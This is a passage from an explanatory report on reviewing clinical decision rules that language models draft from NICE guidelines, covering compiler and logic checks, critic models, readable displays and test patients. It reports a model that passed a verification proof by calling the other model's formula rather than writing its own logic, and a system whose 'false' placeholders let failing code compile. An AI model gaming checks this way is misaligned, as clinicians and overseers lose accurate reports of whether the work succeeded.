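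Many systems fall between the two. *LLM-in-the-Loop execution of clinical quality language* (Eapen, Adaramewa and Li, 2026) describes fixed CQL that calls a language model only when it needs an answer from free text. Two locally run models answered correctly 72% and 93% of the time. For *CDR-Agent* (Xiang, Hsu and colleagues, 2025), researchers transcribed 15 published emergency rules into Python by hand and used a model to find the values in doctors' notes. One rule recommends a neck scan if any of five danger signs is present. In automated tests, the researchers counted a sign as absent if the note didn't mention it, so a note that mentioned none of the five would produce "Imaging not necessary". They suggest that clinicians could supply the missing facts in practice.

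### What each error looks like to a reviewer

Reviewers can spot some kinds of error in models' drafts more easily than others. The table shows how each kind might appear in the CT rule.

| Error | In the CT rule | How a reviewer could find it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Omitted qualifier | "Consider a CT scan", without "urgent" | Compare the rule with the guideline phrase by phrase |
| Invented content | Weight loss "of more than 5%" | Look for the source of each phrase in the guideline |
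| Wrong threshold | "Over 60" for "60 and over", or two features required where one is enough | Check each number and what happens exactly at the limit |
| Lost time order | Diabetes from any year counts as "new-onset" | Try a patient with an old diagnosis |
| Wrong codes | A list named "Weight Loss" that holds the codes for obesity | Open the list |
| Untranslated recommendation | No CT rule at all | Tick off the guideline's recommendations one by one |

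Omissions seem to be the most common error. They were the largest group of errors in Gupta and colleagues' study, where the model dropped words such as "urgent" from otherwise sound rules. In *Improving the Understandability of Clinical Guidelines*, GPT-4 rewrote guidelines in plainer English, and most of the unintended changes were omissions. Omissions are hard to notice because the shortened rule still reads well, and a reviewer who has only the rule sees no sign that a word is missing.

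Invented content was rarer in Gupta and colleagues' study. They found one case in the pancreatic cancer rules, where the model wrote "pancreatic protocol CT", a specific type of scan, but NICE had written only "CT". The longer phrase appears often in the surrounding text. A specialist would find it plausible, so it is harder to catch than an absurd error.

Deng and colleagues found that the model sometimes set wrong thresholds in their trees because it miscounted how many criteria a diagnosis required. They corrected such errors by changing the prompt and regenerating the tree. Because repeated drafts varied so much in the triage study, a reviewer should then recheck the whole tree, not only the part that was wrong. The guideline itself can also contain a wrong number. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, models that checked 28 cancer guidelines found errors in the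 formula for a leukaemia risk score. These errors could make a high-risk patient look low-risk.

The models in both studies had trouble with time. Deng and colleagues' model did not always treat "symptoms lasting more than x weeks" as a condition like any other. Gupta and colleagues' model repeatedly mishandled advice to offer a scan before draining the bile duct, because it didn't represent the drainage as a separate step. The resulting rule might recommend the right scan too late to be useful.

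Most of these studies provide little evidence about wrong codes, because their rules test named facts such as "back pain". Before a hospital could use the rules, someone would still have to attach a value set (a list of codes) to each name. Using published value sets would not fully solve this problem. *Improving VSAC to OMOP Mapping Using LLM Assisted Curation* (Barrett, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that value sets in the American national repository contain errors, and that correcting them has significantly changed the results of quality measures.

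Some recommendations have no rule because they need none. NICE's advice that every cancer alliance should have rapid access to a certain type of scan is about organising services, so no patient's record could trigger it. Other recommendations need a rule but lack a working one, and the code can hide this. *PathWISE* (2026), a system that turns cancer flowcharts into CQL, replaced every step that failed its semantic check with the value "false", so the code always compiled even though fewer than half the steps passed. A rule that depends on such a step can never fire, like the Brigham's lead reminder.

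## What software can check before a person looks

A program can find some faults in a drafted rule without clinical knowledge, such as a missing parenthesis, a code that doesn't exist or a condition that no patient could meet, and it will give the same result every time. Running these checks first saves reviewers from reading broken drafts. But each check detects only a narrow kind of fault, so a rule can pass all of them and still be wrong.

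### Compiling the rule and looking up its codes

A compiler translates code into a form that a computer can run, and stops with an error message if it can't. For CQL, it catches malformed syntax, undefined names, references to parts of the record that the data format doesn't have, and mismatched types, such as a date compared with a number. When Gupta and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 for rules without showing it any worked examples, the programs had invalid syntax, and the clinicians never reviewed them. With examples, the programs ran, but rules still lacked words such as "urgent". A compiler can't detect that omission, because a rule without "urgent" is still valid code.

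A code lookup compares each code in a rule with an official vocabulary. It finds invented codes but not real codes used in the wrong place. Both kinds of error were about equally common in *Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery*, where GPT-5 assigned procedure codes to reports of brain tumour operations. *Large language models as medical code selectors* tested 33 models that chose from a list of search results. Most invented almost no codes, perhaps because of the list, but they seldom declined to choose. In one example, a model picked a code for an unintelligible phrase. As drafting tools invent fewer codes, a lookup will catch a smaller share of their errors.

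Comparing a rule's codes with an approved dictionary, which pairs each clinical idea with its agreed codes, is a stricter test than looking up whether the codes exist. If the CT rule's "Weight Loss" list contained the codes for obesity, it would pass the lookup but fail the comparison. The dictionary still can't show whether local GPs use the agreed codes.

### Conditions that are always true, never true or redundant

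Software can also analyse how a rule combines its conditions with AND, OR and NOT, without using patient data. Wright, Aaron and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Detection of Boolean Logic Errors in Clinical Decision Support Statements*, did this at nine American healthcare organisations that use Epic's record software. The organisations submitted 260,698 logic statements. Most used only one type of operator, as in a list of conditions joined by AND, so they couldn't contain the errors the researchers wanted to find.

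The researchers ran 44,890 of the remaining statements through Espresso, an algorithm developed to simplify electronic circuits. It builds a truth table, which lists the result for every combination of true and false conditions, then searches for a shorter statement with the same results. Any condition missing from the shorter statement never affected the result. The algorithm found errors in 209 statements.

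| Error | Statements | Example | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always true | 27 | The patient has diabetes OR does not have diabetes (a hypothetical case) | The statement excludes nobody |
| Never true | 9 | The patient is an inpatient AND is not an inpatient | A rule that needs the statement can't fire |
| Redundant | 173 | There is a referral to care management, OR there is such a referral AND it meets two further conditions | The two further conditions do nothing |

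Every organisation had at least two errors in its rules, and one had 51. Experienced staff had built and tested the rules, but no organisation had known about its errors. The analysis took less than an hour per organisation on an ordinary computer, so organisations have little reason not to run it. The researchers had no data on how often the faulty rules fired or what happened to patients, so we don't know how much harm the analysis would prevent.

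A redundant condition may indicate a mistake. The statement "diabetes AND (diabetes OR heart failure)" is true for everyone with diabetes, whether or not they have heart failure. Its author may have wanted patients with both diseases or patients with either. The software can show that heart failure makes no difference, but someone who knows the rule's purpose has to decide what to do.

Espresso also treats each condition as a label with no meaning. It would pass "latest BMI below 25 AND latest BMI above 30", which no patient can satisfy. A solver that handles numbers could catch that contradiction. "Pregnant AND has prostatitis" is harder to catch, because ruling it out takes medical knowledge.

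### Dead ends, gaps and placeholders

A guideline with many branches can have errors in how its rules fit together as well as in the individual rules. Programs can search for branches that no patient reaches, paths that end without a recommendation, and rules that give the same patient opposite advice. According to *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, a scoping review, such searches found contradictions and dead ends that human reviewers often missed. One study in the review found that guideline text explicitly covered only 12.6% of theoretical patient profiles. Some of those gaps are probably harmless, since many of those profiles are rare and guidelines deliberately leave room for judgement.

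Full coverage can also be misleading. If the last rule in a set gives the same recommendation to every remaining patient, a search for gaps will find none, even if some of the recommendations are bad.

*PathWISE* combines several of these checks. Its developers applied the system to NHS flowcharts for five cancers: colorectal, lung, skin, upper gastrointestinal and breast. It has five steps:

1. A model that can process images converts the flowchart into boxes and arrows. It also records colours and bold type, which may signal urgency.
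2. An ordinary program follows the arrows and lists every route from a starting box to a final one. It reports loops, dead ends and unconnected boxes.
3. A language model tries to express each box as a definite test on a patient's record, and gives a reason if it can't.
4. A language model writes the CQL, using codes from an approved dictionary and marking any concept the dictionary lacks for a person to map. If the code doesn't compile, the error messages go back to the model for another attempt, up to three times. A second file then combines the boxes into the routes from step 2.
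5. A web service runs the finished rules when a clinician opens a patient's record.

The developers tried three combinations of models on the five flowcharts, producing 15 sets of CQL. All 15 compiled after at most two rounds of correction. Yet the best combination expressed only 89 of 182 boxes as definite tests, and the worst expressed 11 of 183. On the colorectal flowchart alone, two combinations each expressed 50 of the 73 boxes as definite tests, and the third expressed one. Unlike the compiler's check, step 3 therefore depends on the judgement of whichever model is used.

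The list of routes has a similar weakness. The program in step 2 always finds the same routes through a given set of arrows, but a model supplied the arrows. The paper gives 234 routes for lung cancer in one table and 454 in another, probably because the flowchart differed between runs.

In three runs over the same five documents, PathWISE reported 544 "governance findings", meaning problems in the flowcharts that someone should resolve. The total combines the findings from each run (150, 205 and 189), so it must count many problems more than once. Ambiguous wording accounted for 431 of the findings. One box, for example, referred to patients at "high risk of lung cancer" without defining high risk. Others concerned red boxes whose urgency appeared nowhere in the text, and contradictory thresholds for FIT, a stool test for traces of blood. Analysts at NHS England reviewed the same flowcharts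 separately and listed 37 issues, including the FIT contradiction. Eighteen concerned the structure of the charts, which PathWISE can't yet check systematically.

These findings are more useful to a reviewer than the successful compilation, because each points to a clinical decision that nobody has made. The compilation succeeded partly because PathWISE wrote "false" placeholders for boxes it couldn't turn into tests. It isn't clear how many it wrote. According to one passage, every box that failed step 3 received a placeholder, but the results label only 7 to 55 boxes "uncomputable", depending on the models.

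A placeholder that returns "false" disables every route through its box, because a route applies only if every test along it is true. The lung cancer routes averaged almost 15 boxes, and a "false" in any one of them would disable the route. In a rule that contains a NOT, the effect is reversed. If a rule suggests a scan for anyone who has NOT had one recently, and "had one recently" is a placeholder, the rule would treat every patient as having had no recent scan.

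PathWISE alerts the clinician to unresolved boxes. The developers tested one combination of models on 25 invented patients, and 18 received the correct recommendation. For the other seven, the system produced a message listing the criteria that needed human review. This is safer than giving no warning, but the doctor treating the patient still has to finish the rule. A hospital could instead search each rule for placeholders and release it only after someone had replaced them.

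### A wrong rule that passes every check

Without its brackets, the CT rule means "(60 or over AND weight loss AND diarrhoea) OR back pain OR abdominal pain", and so on through the remaining features. It contains no placeholders and passes all the checks described so far.

| Check | Why the faulty rule passes |
| --- | --- |
| Compiler | Mixing AND and OR without brackets is valid code |
| Code lookup | The codes are the same as in the correct rule |
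| Logic minimisation | The condition is true for some patients and false for others, and each of its nine parts can change the result |
| Branch search | Some patient could satisfy each alternative, and all of them lead to a finished action |

Nine true-or-false conditions have 512 possible combinations. The correct rule is true for 127 of them and the faulty one for 505. A program can calculate both numbers, but nothing in either rule shows which is right. A test patient aged 25 with only back pain would expose the fault if someone had already decided that the rule shouldn't fire for that patient. Otherwise, a person or a program has to compare the rule with NICE's text.

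### A second model as critic

A language model can make that comparison, since it can process both the guideline and the code. The closest clinical evidence comes from checking guidelines rather than rules. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, Gemini 2.5 Pro listed suspected errors, a GPT model filtered the list, and the researchers verified what remained. The models found a median of 16.5 formal errors per guideline, such as typing mistakes and inconsistencies, as well as several errors that could affect care. Verifying the flagged errors shows that a model's review can be useful, but not how many errors both models missed.

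Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, measured both kinds of mistake. They gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct and a faulty solution, and asked whether the code met the written requirement. On one set of tasks, GPT-4o accepted 2.4% of the faulty programs and rejected 26.2% of the correct ones. When it also had to explain its answer, it accepted no faulty programs but rejected 58.5% of the correct ones. Many of the models' false objections cited requirements that weren't in the text. A critic might similarly flag the CT rule for setting no percentage for weight loss, although NICE gives none. These models are old, and newer ones may do much better. Anyone who uses a critic should still measure its false objections as well as its misses, because clinicians who have dismissed many groundless warnings may not read the next one carefully.

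Software can also compare two models' separate translations of the same text. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026) tested this on the numerical entry criteria for clinical trials, such as age limits and laboratory values. One model wrote a formal specification, another wrote a program, and a verifier tried to prove that the two matched. When both models started from the same list of extracted facts, the proof succeeded for 50 of 52 documents. But the shared list left little room for the two versions to differ. If it had omitted an age limit, both versions would have lacked it and the proof would still have succeeded.

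When each model worked from the original text, agreement was much lower. It was 59.3% with GPT-4.1-mini in both roles and 34.4% with a newer pair, GPT-5.6-luna and GPT-5.4-mini. Some of the disagreement came from the instructions, which had one model follow the text literally and the other infer thresholds that the text only implied. In one case with a weaker pair, the second model passed the proof by calling the first model's formula instead of writing its own logic.

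*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes a round-trip check for medical device requirements. A model turns the formal version of a requirement back into words and then formalises those words again, and a solver tests whether the two formal versions are equivalent. This can expose ambiguous wording, but it won't catch an error that both steps preserve. If a rule has the wrong age limit of 70, for example, the model would write "aged 70 or over" and then formalise that as 70 again.

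Even models that work separately may make the same mistake. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI coding agents write programs from one specification for a missile defence system, then ran the 48 that passed an initial screening on a million test inputs. Two or more programs failed on the same input in 429 cases, whereas independent errors would have produced about 115. Many of the programs shared one geometric mistake, even though different agents had written them in different programming languages. Other shared failures came from an ambiguity in the specification. Clinical guidelines contain many ambiguities too, and two models could easily both treat "new-onset diabetes" as diabetes that began at any time.

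Models that judge other models' work share errors too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers to a prompt. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. To estimate how many independent judges a panel is equivalent to, the researchers use the formula *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), where *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. Here *r* was 0.56, so the three models were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

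A critic model from another company may still share errors with the model that wrote the rule. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors, but Hossain and colleagues found that errors overlapped about as much between companies as within one. Neither study used clinical rules, so the amount of overlap on them is unknown.

Extra versions can still help. When Ron and colleagues took a majority vote among three programs, average failures fell from 387 to 131 per million inputs, mostly because the other two programs outvoted the occasional very bad one. For a clinical rule, though, finding where drafts disagree is more useful than taking a vote. If a second draft of the CT rule has the brackets and the first doesn't, software can list the combinations on which they differ, starting with a young adult who has only back pain.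 A clinician can decide which result is right for that patient without reading either draft. Even if the two drafts agree, the reviewer still has to compare the rule with the guideline.

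## Reading a rule without reading code

A reviewer who can't program needs to see a rule's logic in some form other than code to compare the rule with its guideline. Software can present the logic as a sentence, an indented list, a table or a flowchart. A fault that is obvious in one of these forms can be hard to see in another, as the missing brackets in the CT rule show.

### One fault in several displays

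The displays below keep only two of the seven features, diarrhoea and back pain, so that each fits in a few lines. NICE's recommendation requires age 60 or over, weight loss and at least one of the features. Without brackets, the code is:

```
AgeInYears() >= 60
  and exists ([Condition: "Weight Loss"])
  and exists ([Condition: "Diarrhoea"])
  or exists ([Condition: "Back Pain"])
```

The computer groups the first three lines, so back pain alone is enough at any age. Nothing in the layout suggests this.

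A language model might write that the code "suggests an urgent CT scan for patients aged 60 or over with weight loss and either diarrhoea or back pain". This free paraphrase, in which the model chooses its own words, matches the guideline but not the code.

Controlled natural language is restricted English that a program produces from the rule by fixed templates, so the same logic always gives the same sentence. A simple template would produce "the patient is 60 or over and the record has weight loss and the record has diarrhoea or the record has back pain". Every word of that matches the code, but a clinician could still read it as NICE intended. To expose the fault, the template has to show how the conditions are grouped:

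> Suggest an urgent CT scan if ANY of these is true:
> - ALL of these are true:
>   - the patient is 60 or over
>   - the record has weight loss
>   - the record has diarrhoea
> - the record has back pain

Back pain now appears on its own line as a sufficient reason for a scan. In the correct rule, the first line would be "ALL of these", and back pain and diarrhoea would be together in a smaller "ANY" group.

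A decision table gives each combination of facts a row and puts the result at the end. For the faulty rule, it would look like this:

| Aged 60 or over | Weight loss | Diarrhoea | Back pain | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes or no | Suggest a scan |
| Yes or no | Yes or no | Yes or no | Yes | Suggest a scan |
| Any other combination | | | | No suggestion |

The fault is in the second row, where the first two cells should contain "Yes". This table merges rows that differ only in facts that don't affect the result. Without merging, it would have 16 rows, and a table for the full CT rule would have 512, which few people would read.

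A decision tree asks one question at a time:

```
Is the patient 60 or over?
  No  -> Back pain?
           Yes -> suggest a scan
           No  -> no suggestion
  Yes -> Weight loss?
           No  -> Back pain?
                    Yes -> suggest a scan
                    No  -> no suggestion
           Yes -> Diarrhoea?
                    Yes -> suggest a scan
                    No  -> Back pain?
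                             Yes -> suggest a scan
                             No  -> no suggestion
```

In a correct tree, the first "No" would lead straight to "no suggestion". Here it leads to another question, so the reader can see that a younger patient might still get a scan. The tree's size is also a clue. With all seven features, the correct rule needs nine questions in this layout. The faulty one needs 21 because it repeats the feature questions for patients who are too young or have no weight loss.

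The list, table and tree reveal the fault only if a program generates them from the finished code. If a model draws a flowchart from the guideline and then writes the code, the flowchart can match the guideline even when the code does not.

### Why a model's summary can hide a fault

A model that has just written the CT rule usually still has the guideline in its input when it explains the code. Names such as "Has Another Feature" also indicate what the code is supposed to do. The explanation may therefore describe the intended rule instead of the actual one.

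*Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code* (Khatib, 2026) tested how closely summaries follow code. The study had a model summarise a program, made a small change to the program's logic, and checked whether the model's summary changed to match. Only 49.3% of the summaries were accurate across 150 altered versions of 50 human-written programs. The models often described what the program seemed designed to do and missed the alteration. Newer models may do better, but a reviewer has no easy way to tell which summaries are accurate.

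A template translates each piece of code without any information about the author's intention, so it can make this mistake only when a label is misleading. For example, it would print "the record has weight loss" even if the value set with that label held codes for obesity. A tool can reduce this risk by printing the official names of the codes next to the label.

For *What It Wants Me To Say* (2023), Liu, Sarkar and colleagues built a spreadsheet tool that uses templates in this way. The user types a request, a model writes Python code, and an ordinary program translates the code into short English steps that the user can edit. In the paper's worked example, a journalist has a table of astronauts and asks for their average mission length. The model's code works out how many missions each astronaut flew by counting occurrences of "STS", which appears in the names of space shuttle flights.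 Some astronauts never flew on the shuttle, so their results are blank.

The tool describes this step as dividing the flight hours by "count 'STS' from column Missions". The journalist sees that the code isn't counting every mission, and edits the step to count the commas between missions and add one. A free paraphrase might have hidden the error by describing the same code as "divides flight hours by the number of missions", which was the intended calculation.

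The example is more persuasive than the experiment that followed. Twenty-four people used either this tool or a version that gave general guidance on phrasing requests. Everyone completed all three tasks, and the two groups did not differ significantly in time or number of attempts. The tasks may have been too easy to show a difference between the tools, and 14 of the participants had moderate or high programming experience.

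Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations*, found a clearer benefit. Their tool, STEPS, explains database queries written in SQL. It uses fixed rules to translate each part of a query into English and lists the parts in the order in which the computer runs them. If a step is wrong, the user edits the English and the tool rewrites that part of the query.

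Twenty-four people, ten of whom had never used SQL, tried STEPS and two older tools. They had ten minutes with each tool to complete up to eight tasks.

| Tool | How users correct a query | Tasks completed | Correct | Share of completed tasks that were correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STEPS | Edit the English steps | 6.7 | 5.7 | 86% |
| DIY | Choose alternatives from menus | 5.4 | 3.5 | 68% |
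| MISP | Answer yes-or-no questions | 3.0 | 1.7 | 57% |

People who didn't know SQL did about as well as those who did, although the groups were small. Some of the improvement probably came from easier editing, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reading. Even with STEPS, about one in seven completed queries was wrong. When Tian and colleagues simulated a user who noticed every error and described each correction perfectly, accuracy was about 98%, so many of the remaining errors probably came from people overlooking mistakes or misdescribing corrections.

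Templates are also limited in practice because someone has to write one for every construct in the language. Liu and colleagues' tool covers only part of Python. A clinical tool should alert the reviewer to any CQL it can't translate, because silently skipping it would produce a readable but incomplete rule.

### "And", "or" and "not"

A faithful translation can still mislead, because "and", "or" and "not" are looser in everyday English than in code.

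| Wording | What a reader may understand | What a literal computer rule does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exclude patients with asthma and diabetes | Exclude people with either disease | Excludes only people with both |
| Include patients with back pain or nausea | Include people with one feature, perhaps not both | Includes people with one or both |
| Include patients with NOT diabetes OR heart failure | Include people with neither disease | Includes everyone without diabetes, and everyone with heart failure |

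In the last row, a patient with both diseases would qualify, because NOT applies only to diabetes.

People readily use "and" and "or" when they describe rules. In a doctoral thesis on how non-programmers understand automation, Andrao recounts an earlier study in which 20 non-programmers wrote 371 descriptions of how a smart home should behave. About 23% of the descriptions used "and" or "or" logic. This doesn't show that the writers could correctly predict what a computer would do with their descriptions.

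The thesis also describes a psychological theory that may explain some mistakes, which is that people understand a description by imagining the situations in which it is true and tend not to imagine those in which it is false. Errors become more likely as the reader has to imagine more situations. "Weight loss and back pain" requires one mental picture, whereas seven features joined by "or" require several. A rule with NOT is harder because the reader has to consider what it excludes. If the theory applies to clinical rules, headings such as "ALL of these", "ANY of these" and "NONE of these" should help, since the reader no longer has to work out the grouping from words like "and" and "or" in a long sentence.

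### When a rule runs

Readers also disagree about when a rule acts. Huang and Cakmak (2015) studied this in *Supporting Mental Model Accuracy in Trigger-Action Programming*, using smart-home rules, which have the same if-then form as clinical ones. They distinguished events, which happen at one moment ("the doorbell rings"), from states, which last ("it is raining").

In their first study, 60 people, about half of whom had never programmed, read short rules and said when each action would happen. When the trigger was a single event, they answered 76% of the time that the action would start immediately. When it was a single state, they answered only 37% of the time that the action would start as soon as the state began, and many thought it could start at any time while the state lasted. For a rule that combined two states ("if it is raining and it is between 3:00 and 4:00 pm"), no interpretation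 had a majority.

Participants also disagreed about when an action would end. They expected the lights to stay on in 56% of answers when an event had turned them on, but in only 33% when a state had, because many people assumed the lights would go off when the state ended. The lights would actually stay on unless someone had written a second rule to turn them off.

People made similar mistakes when they wrote rules themselves. In a second study, Huang and Cakmak asked 42 people to write a rule that would send an email on days when they arrived at work by 9:00. Half wrote "If I arrive at work and it turns 9:00 am", which works only for someone who arrives at exactly 9:00. The rule sounds sensible, so a reviewer who knew what the writer wanted could easily approve it.

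The CT rule could cause the same confusion. Suppose a 59-year-old patient has weight loss and back pain on record and then turns 60. The condition becomes true on the patient's birthday, but no suggestion appears, because the rule runs only when a GP adds a symptom or diagnosis. If the patient's next visit is for a repeat prescription, the GP may not see a suggestion then either. A clinician who read only "if the patient is 60 or over and has weight loss and back pain" might expect one on both occasions.

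Putting WHEN before the trigger and IF before the condition may not be enough to prevent this. Andrao, Treccani and Zancanaro (2025), in *Making trigger-action rules more comprehensible*, tested such words on 85 non-programmers. Participants tended to prefer "when" for events and "while" for states, but "when" was no better than "if" at helping them tell the two apart. A more explicit wording for the CT rule might be "Each time a GP adds a symptom or diagnosis, check the record once". Reviewers could then ask whether that is the right moment to check, but this wording would need testing to see whether they understand it better.

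Brackenbury, Deora and colleagues (2019), in *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming*, looked at a wider range of faults. They identified ten classes of bug, which involved the order in which rules run, their timing, or users' mistaken expectations. They asked 153 people to predict what prewritten rules would do. Half of the rules had bugs, and for most of the ten classes, people were worse at predicting a rule's behaviour when it contained one. This is a serious problem for review by reading, because faulty rules are the ones reviewers most need to understand.

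### Judging code by its explanation

Recent experiments with model-written code have found the same weakness, even among programmers. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) gave 86 Python programmers short functions with assertions that older models had written. An assertion is a statement that should always hold for a program's output, such as "the list is sorted and has no duplicates". The programmers recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones, and they were about equally confident in both cases. More experienced programmers did no better.

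Adding an explanation in English didn't improve participants' accuracy, even when it matched the assertion exactly. When the explanation left out part of the assertion, accuracy was 54.3%, compared with 62.7% with no explanation. That gap could be due to chance, but participants were significantly more confident with the incomplete explanations. A clinical summary could mislead in the same way. "Reminds doctors to test two-year-olds for lead" would have been a reasonable description of the broken reminder at the Brigham, but it would have left out the smoking condition that helped stop the reminder from firing.

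Kaufman and Murali also asked ten programmers to think aloud as they judged five assertions each. The programmers tended to do best when they could compare the assertion with the function's description phrase by phrase. They were wrong in 7 of the 12 cases where they relied partly on intuition. In the main experiment, participants took an average of 97 seconds to accept a wrong assertion and 123 seconds to identify one as wrong.

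Clinicians who can't program would see only the explanation. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, studied marketing and sales professionals in that position. A model wrote code to analyse a television company's sales, and the researchers checked its explanations and corrected them to match the code. They warned participants that the AI often made mistakes, asked them to find the flaws and offered a bonus to the best performers.

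The ten people in the first survey found many real flaws, but they didn't find any of them reliably, and all ten missed some that could have led to bad decisions. They were better at spotting a wrong step than a missing one. For example, most didn't notice when the model's explanation of sudden sales peaks left out holidays, although marketing staff know that holidays affect sales. Their difficulty was therefore not just a lack of technical knowledge.

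A second survey, with 18 people and new model answers, divided the explanations into numbered steps. This helped people notice one fairly obvious flaw, in which the model tried only one price when it was supposed to find the best price between $800 and $1,200. Eight of the nine people who saw only the steps noticed it, compared with five of ten in the first survey. When each step also included alternative methods, only four of nine noticed. These differences are weak evidence because the groups were so small, but the extra technical detail may have distracted people from a simple mistake.

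The marketing staff also had no reference text that set out the right method. A clinician reviewing the CT rule can compare it with NICE's recommendation, so clinicians may do better. None of these experiments compared text with tables or trees, so they don't show which of the three a clinician would read most accurately.

### What reading can and can't find

Omissions are hard for readers to notice because they leave no visible gap, and they are hard for software to find too. Palekar, Fernandes and Roesner (2019), in *Analysis of the Susceptibility of Smart Home Programming Interfaces*, sorted errors in smart-home rules into nine classes and considered which ones software could detect. Software could not detect a missing trigger or action from the rule alone, because whether something is missing depends on what the user wanted. In one example, a person asks the system to lock the front and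 back doors at 9 pm but forgets the basement door. The resulting rule is complete and readable, but it leaves the basement door unlocked.

To find this kind of error, a reviewer has to start from the guideline and look for each of its phrases in the rule, including "urgent" and "direct access".

| Fault in the CT rule | Can a non-programmer find it by reading? | What the reviewer needs to see |
| --- | --- | --- |
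| Missing brackets | Yes | An indented list, merged table or tree that a program made from the code |
| Age limit of 70 | Yes | The guideline next to a template translation |
| "Urgent" left out | Yes, but easy to miss | The full guideline, checked phrase by phrase |
| An extra condition, such as smoking | Yes | A complete translation, because a summary may leave it out |
| A trigger that runs at the wrong time | Sometimes | The trigger on its own line, with the moment spelled out |
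| Obesity codes in the "Weight Loss" list | Only if the codes are visible | The official name of every code |
| GPs who type weight loss as free text | No | Results from a search of local records |

Each "yes" means the fault is visible, but a reviewer may still miss it. The programmers in Kaufman and Murali's experiment had everything they needed to identify the wrong assertions but missed about half of them.

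## Testing a rule with example patients

Reviewers can run a rule on example patients instead of working out from its text what it would do. The reviewer invents a patient, writes down what the rule should do for that patient, runs the rule, and compares the result with the written answer. None of these steps requires code, although someone has to provide a screen for entering patients and running the rule.

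The reviewer writes down the expected answer before running the rule, because it has to be decided independently of the rule's output, normally from the guideline. Once "suggest an urgent CT scan" is on the screen, it is easy to think of a reason why a scan makes sense for that patient. A reviewer who has already written "no suggestion" has to explain why the rule's output differs.

### Ten patients for the CT rule

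A computer can quickly run the CT rule on all 512 combinations of its nine yes-or-no conditions, but someone would have to supply the expected answer for each one, so the reviewer needs a much smaller selection.

Without the brackets, the rule fires for 505 combinations instead of 127. It still fires for every combination the correct rule would flag, so the 378 errors are all false alerts. Because the rule is wrong for 74% of the combinations, a few test patients should be enough to reveal the mistake.

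One sensible approach is to choose patients who show that each condition can change the result by itself. If two patients differ only in age, and only the older one should get a suggestion, they test the age condition. Software engineers call this modified condition/decision coverage. Nine conditions need nine such pairs, but one patient can belong to several pairs, so ten patients are enough.

| Patient | 60 or over | Weight loss | Other features | Expected answer | Rule without brackets |
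| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Diarrhoea | Suggest a scan | Suggests a scan |
| 2 | No | Yes | Diarrhoea | No suggestion | No suggestion |
| 3 | Yes | No | Diarrhoea | No suggestion | No suggestion |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | None | No suggestion | No suggestion |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Back pain | Suggest a scan | Suggests a scan |
| 6 to 10 | Yes | Yes | One each of the remaining five | Suggest a scan | Suggests a scan |

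Pairing patient 1 with each of patients 2, 3 and 4 tests age, weight loss and diarrhoea. Pairing patient 4 with each of patients 5 to 10 tests the other six features.

The faulty rule passes all ten tests. Without the brackets, the rule still applies the age and weight-loss conditions to diarrhoea but not to the other features, and patients 2 and 3 both have diarrhoea. A reviewer could easily choose these patients, because diarrhoea comes first in NICE's list.

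Giving patient 2 back pain instead of diarrhoea exposes the fault. The faulty rule suggests a scan, but the expected answer is still "no suggestion" because the patient is too young. Patient 2 now forms a pair with patient 5, so ten patients still cover all nine conditions. Giving patients 2 and 3 different features is a good habit, because the missing brackets leave only one feature correctly grouped and at least one of the two patients will get a false alert.

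Three combinations picked at random would expose the missing brackets about 98% of the time, but random choice is poor at finding other faults. If a drafter left constipation out of the rule, the result would change only for a patient aged 60 or over with weight loss, constipation and none of the other six features, which is one combination in 512. The table includes that patient, whom a random selection would almost certainly miss.

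### Ages, gaps and the wording of the alert

Reducing each condition to yes or no hides some details that can go wrong, so the reviewer should add a few patients.

| Extra patient | Expected answer | Fault this could expose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turns 60 on the day of the test, with weight loss and nausea | Suggest a scan | "Over 60" instead of "60 and over" |
| Aged 59, with weight loss and vomiting | No suggestion | An age limit of 55 |
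| Aged 70, with weight loss and diabetes diagnosed in 1996 | No suggestion | No time limit on "new-onset" |
| Aged 70, with back pain, and weight loss only in the GP's typed notes | The reviewer has to decide | A missed alert because there is no code |

The 59-year-old and the 60-year-old are boundary cases, patients on either side of a limit. If patient 2 in the main table were 45, a rule with the wrong age limit, 50, would still pass the test. The two boundary patients would expose such an error. Their birth dates must be set relative to the test date, because the rule calculates age as of today and a patient stored as a 59-year-old will soon turn 60.

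The rule will miss the patient with typed notes, though NICE's recommendation clearly applies. A reviewer might accept this and write "no suggestion" as the expected answer. Or they might write "suggest a scan", see the test fail, and ask for a rule that also compares recorded weights. The guideline doesn't settle which answer to write, but having to write one makes the reviewer choose knowingly.

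The expected answer also has to include what the GP will see. A test that records only whether the rule fired would pass a draft that omitted the word "urgent". For patient 1, the full answer is a suggestion to consider an urgent direct access CT scan, or an urgent ultrasound if CT is not available. The CQL contains only the condition, so the reviewer has to run this test on the complete rule, starting with a GP adding a symptom to the record.

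Test patients can also contain the same errors as the rule. Suppose the "Weight Loss" list holds the codes for obesity, and an analyst builds the test patients by copying codes from that list. Patient 1 then has a code for obesity, the rule fires as expected and the test passes. Entering the patients through the same screens that GPs use avoids this problem.

### What happened when spreadsheet users tested their work

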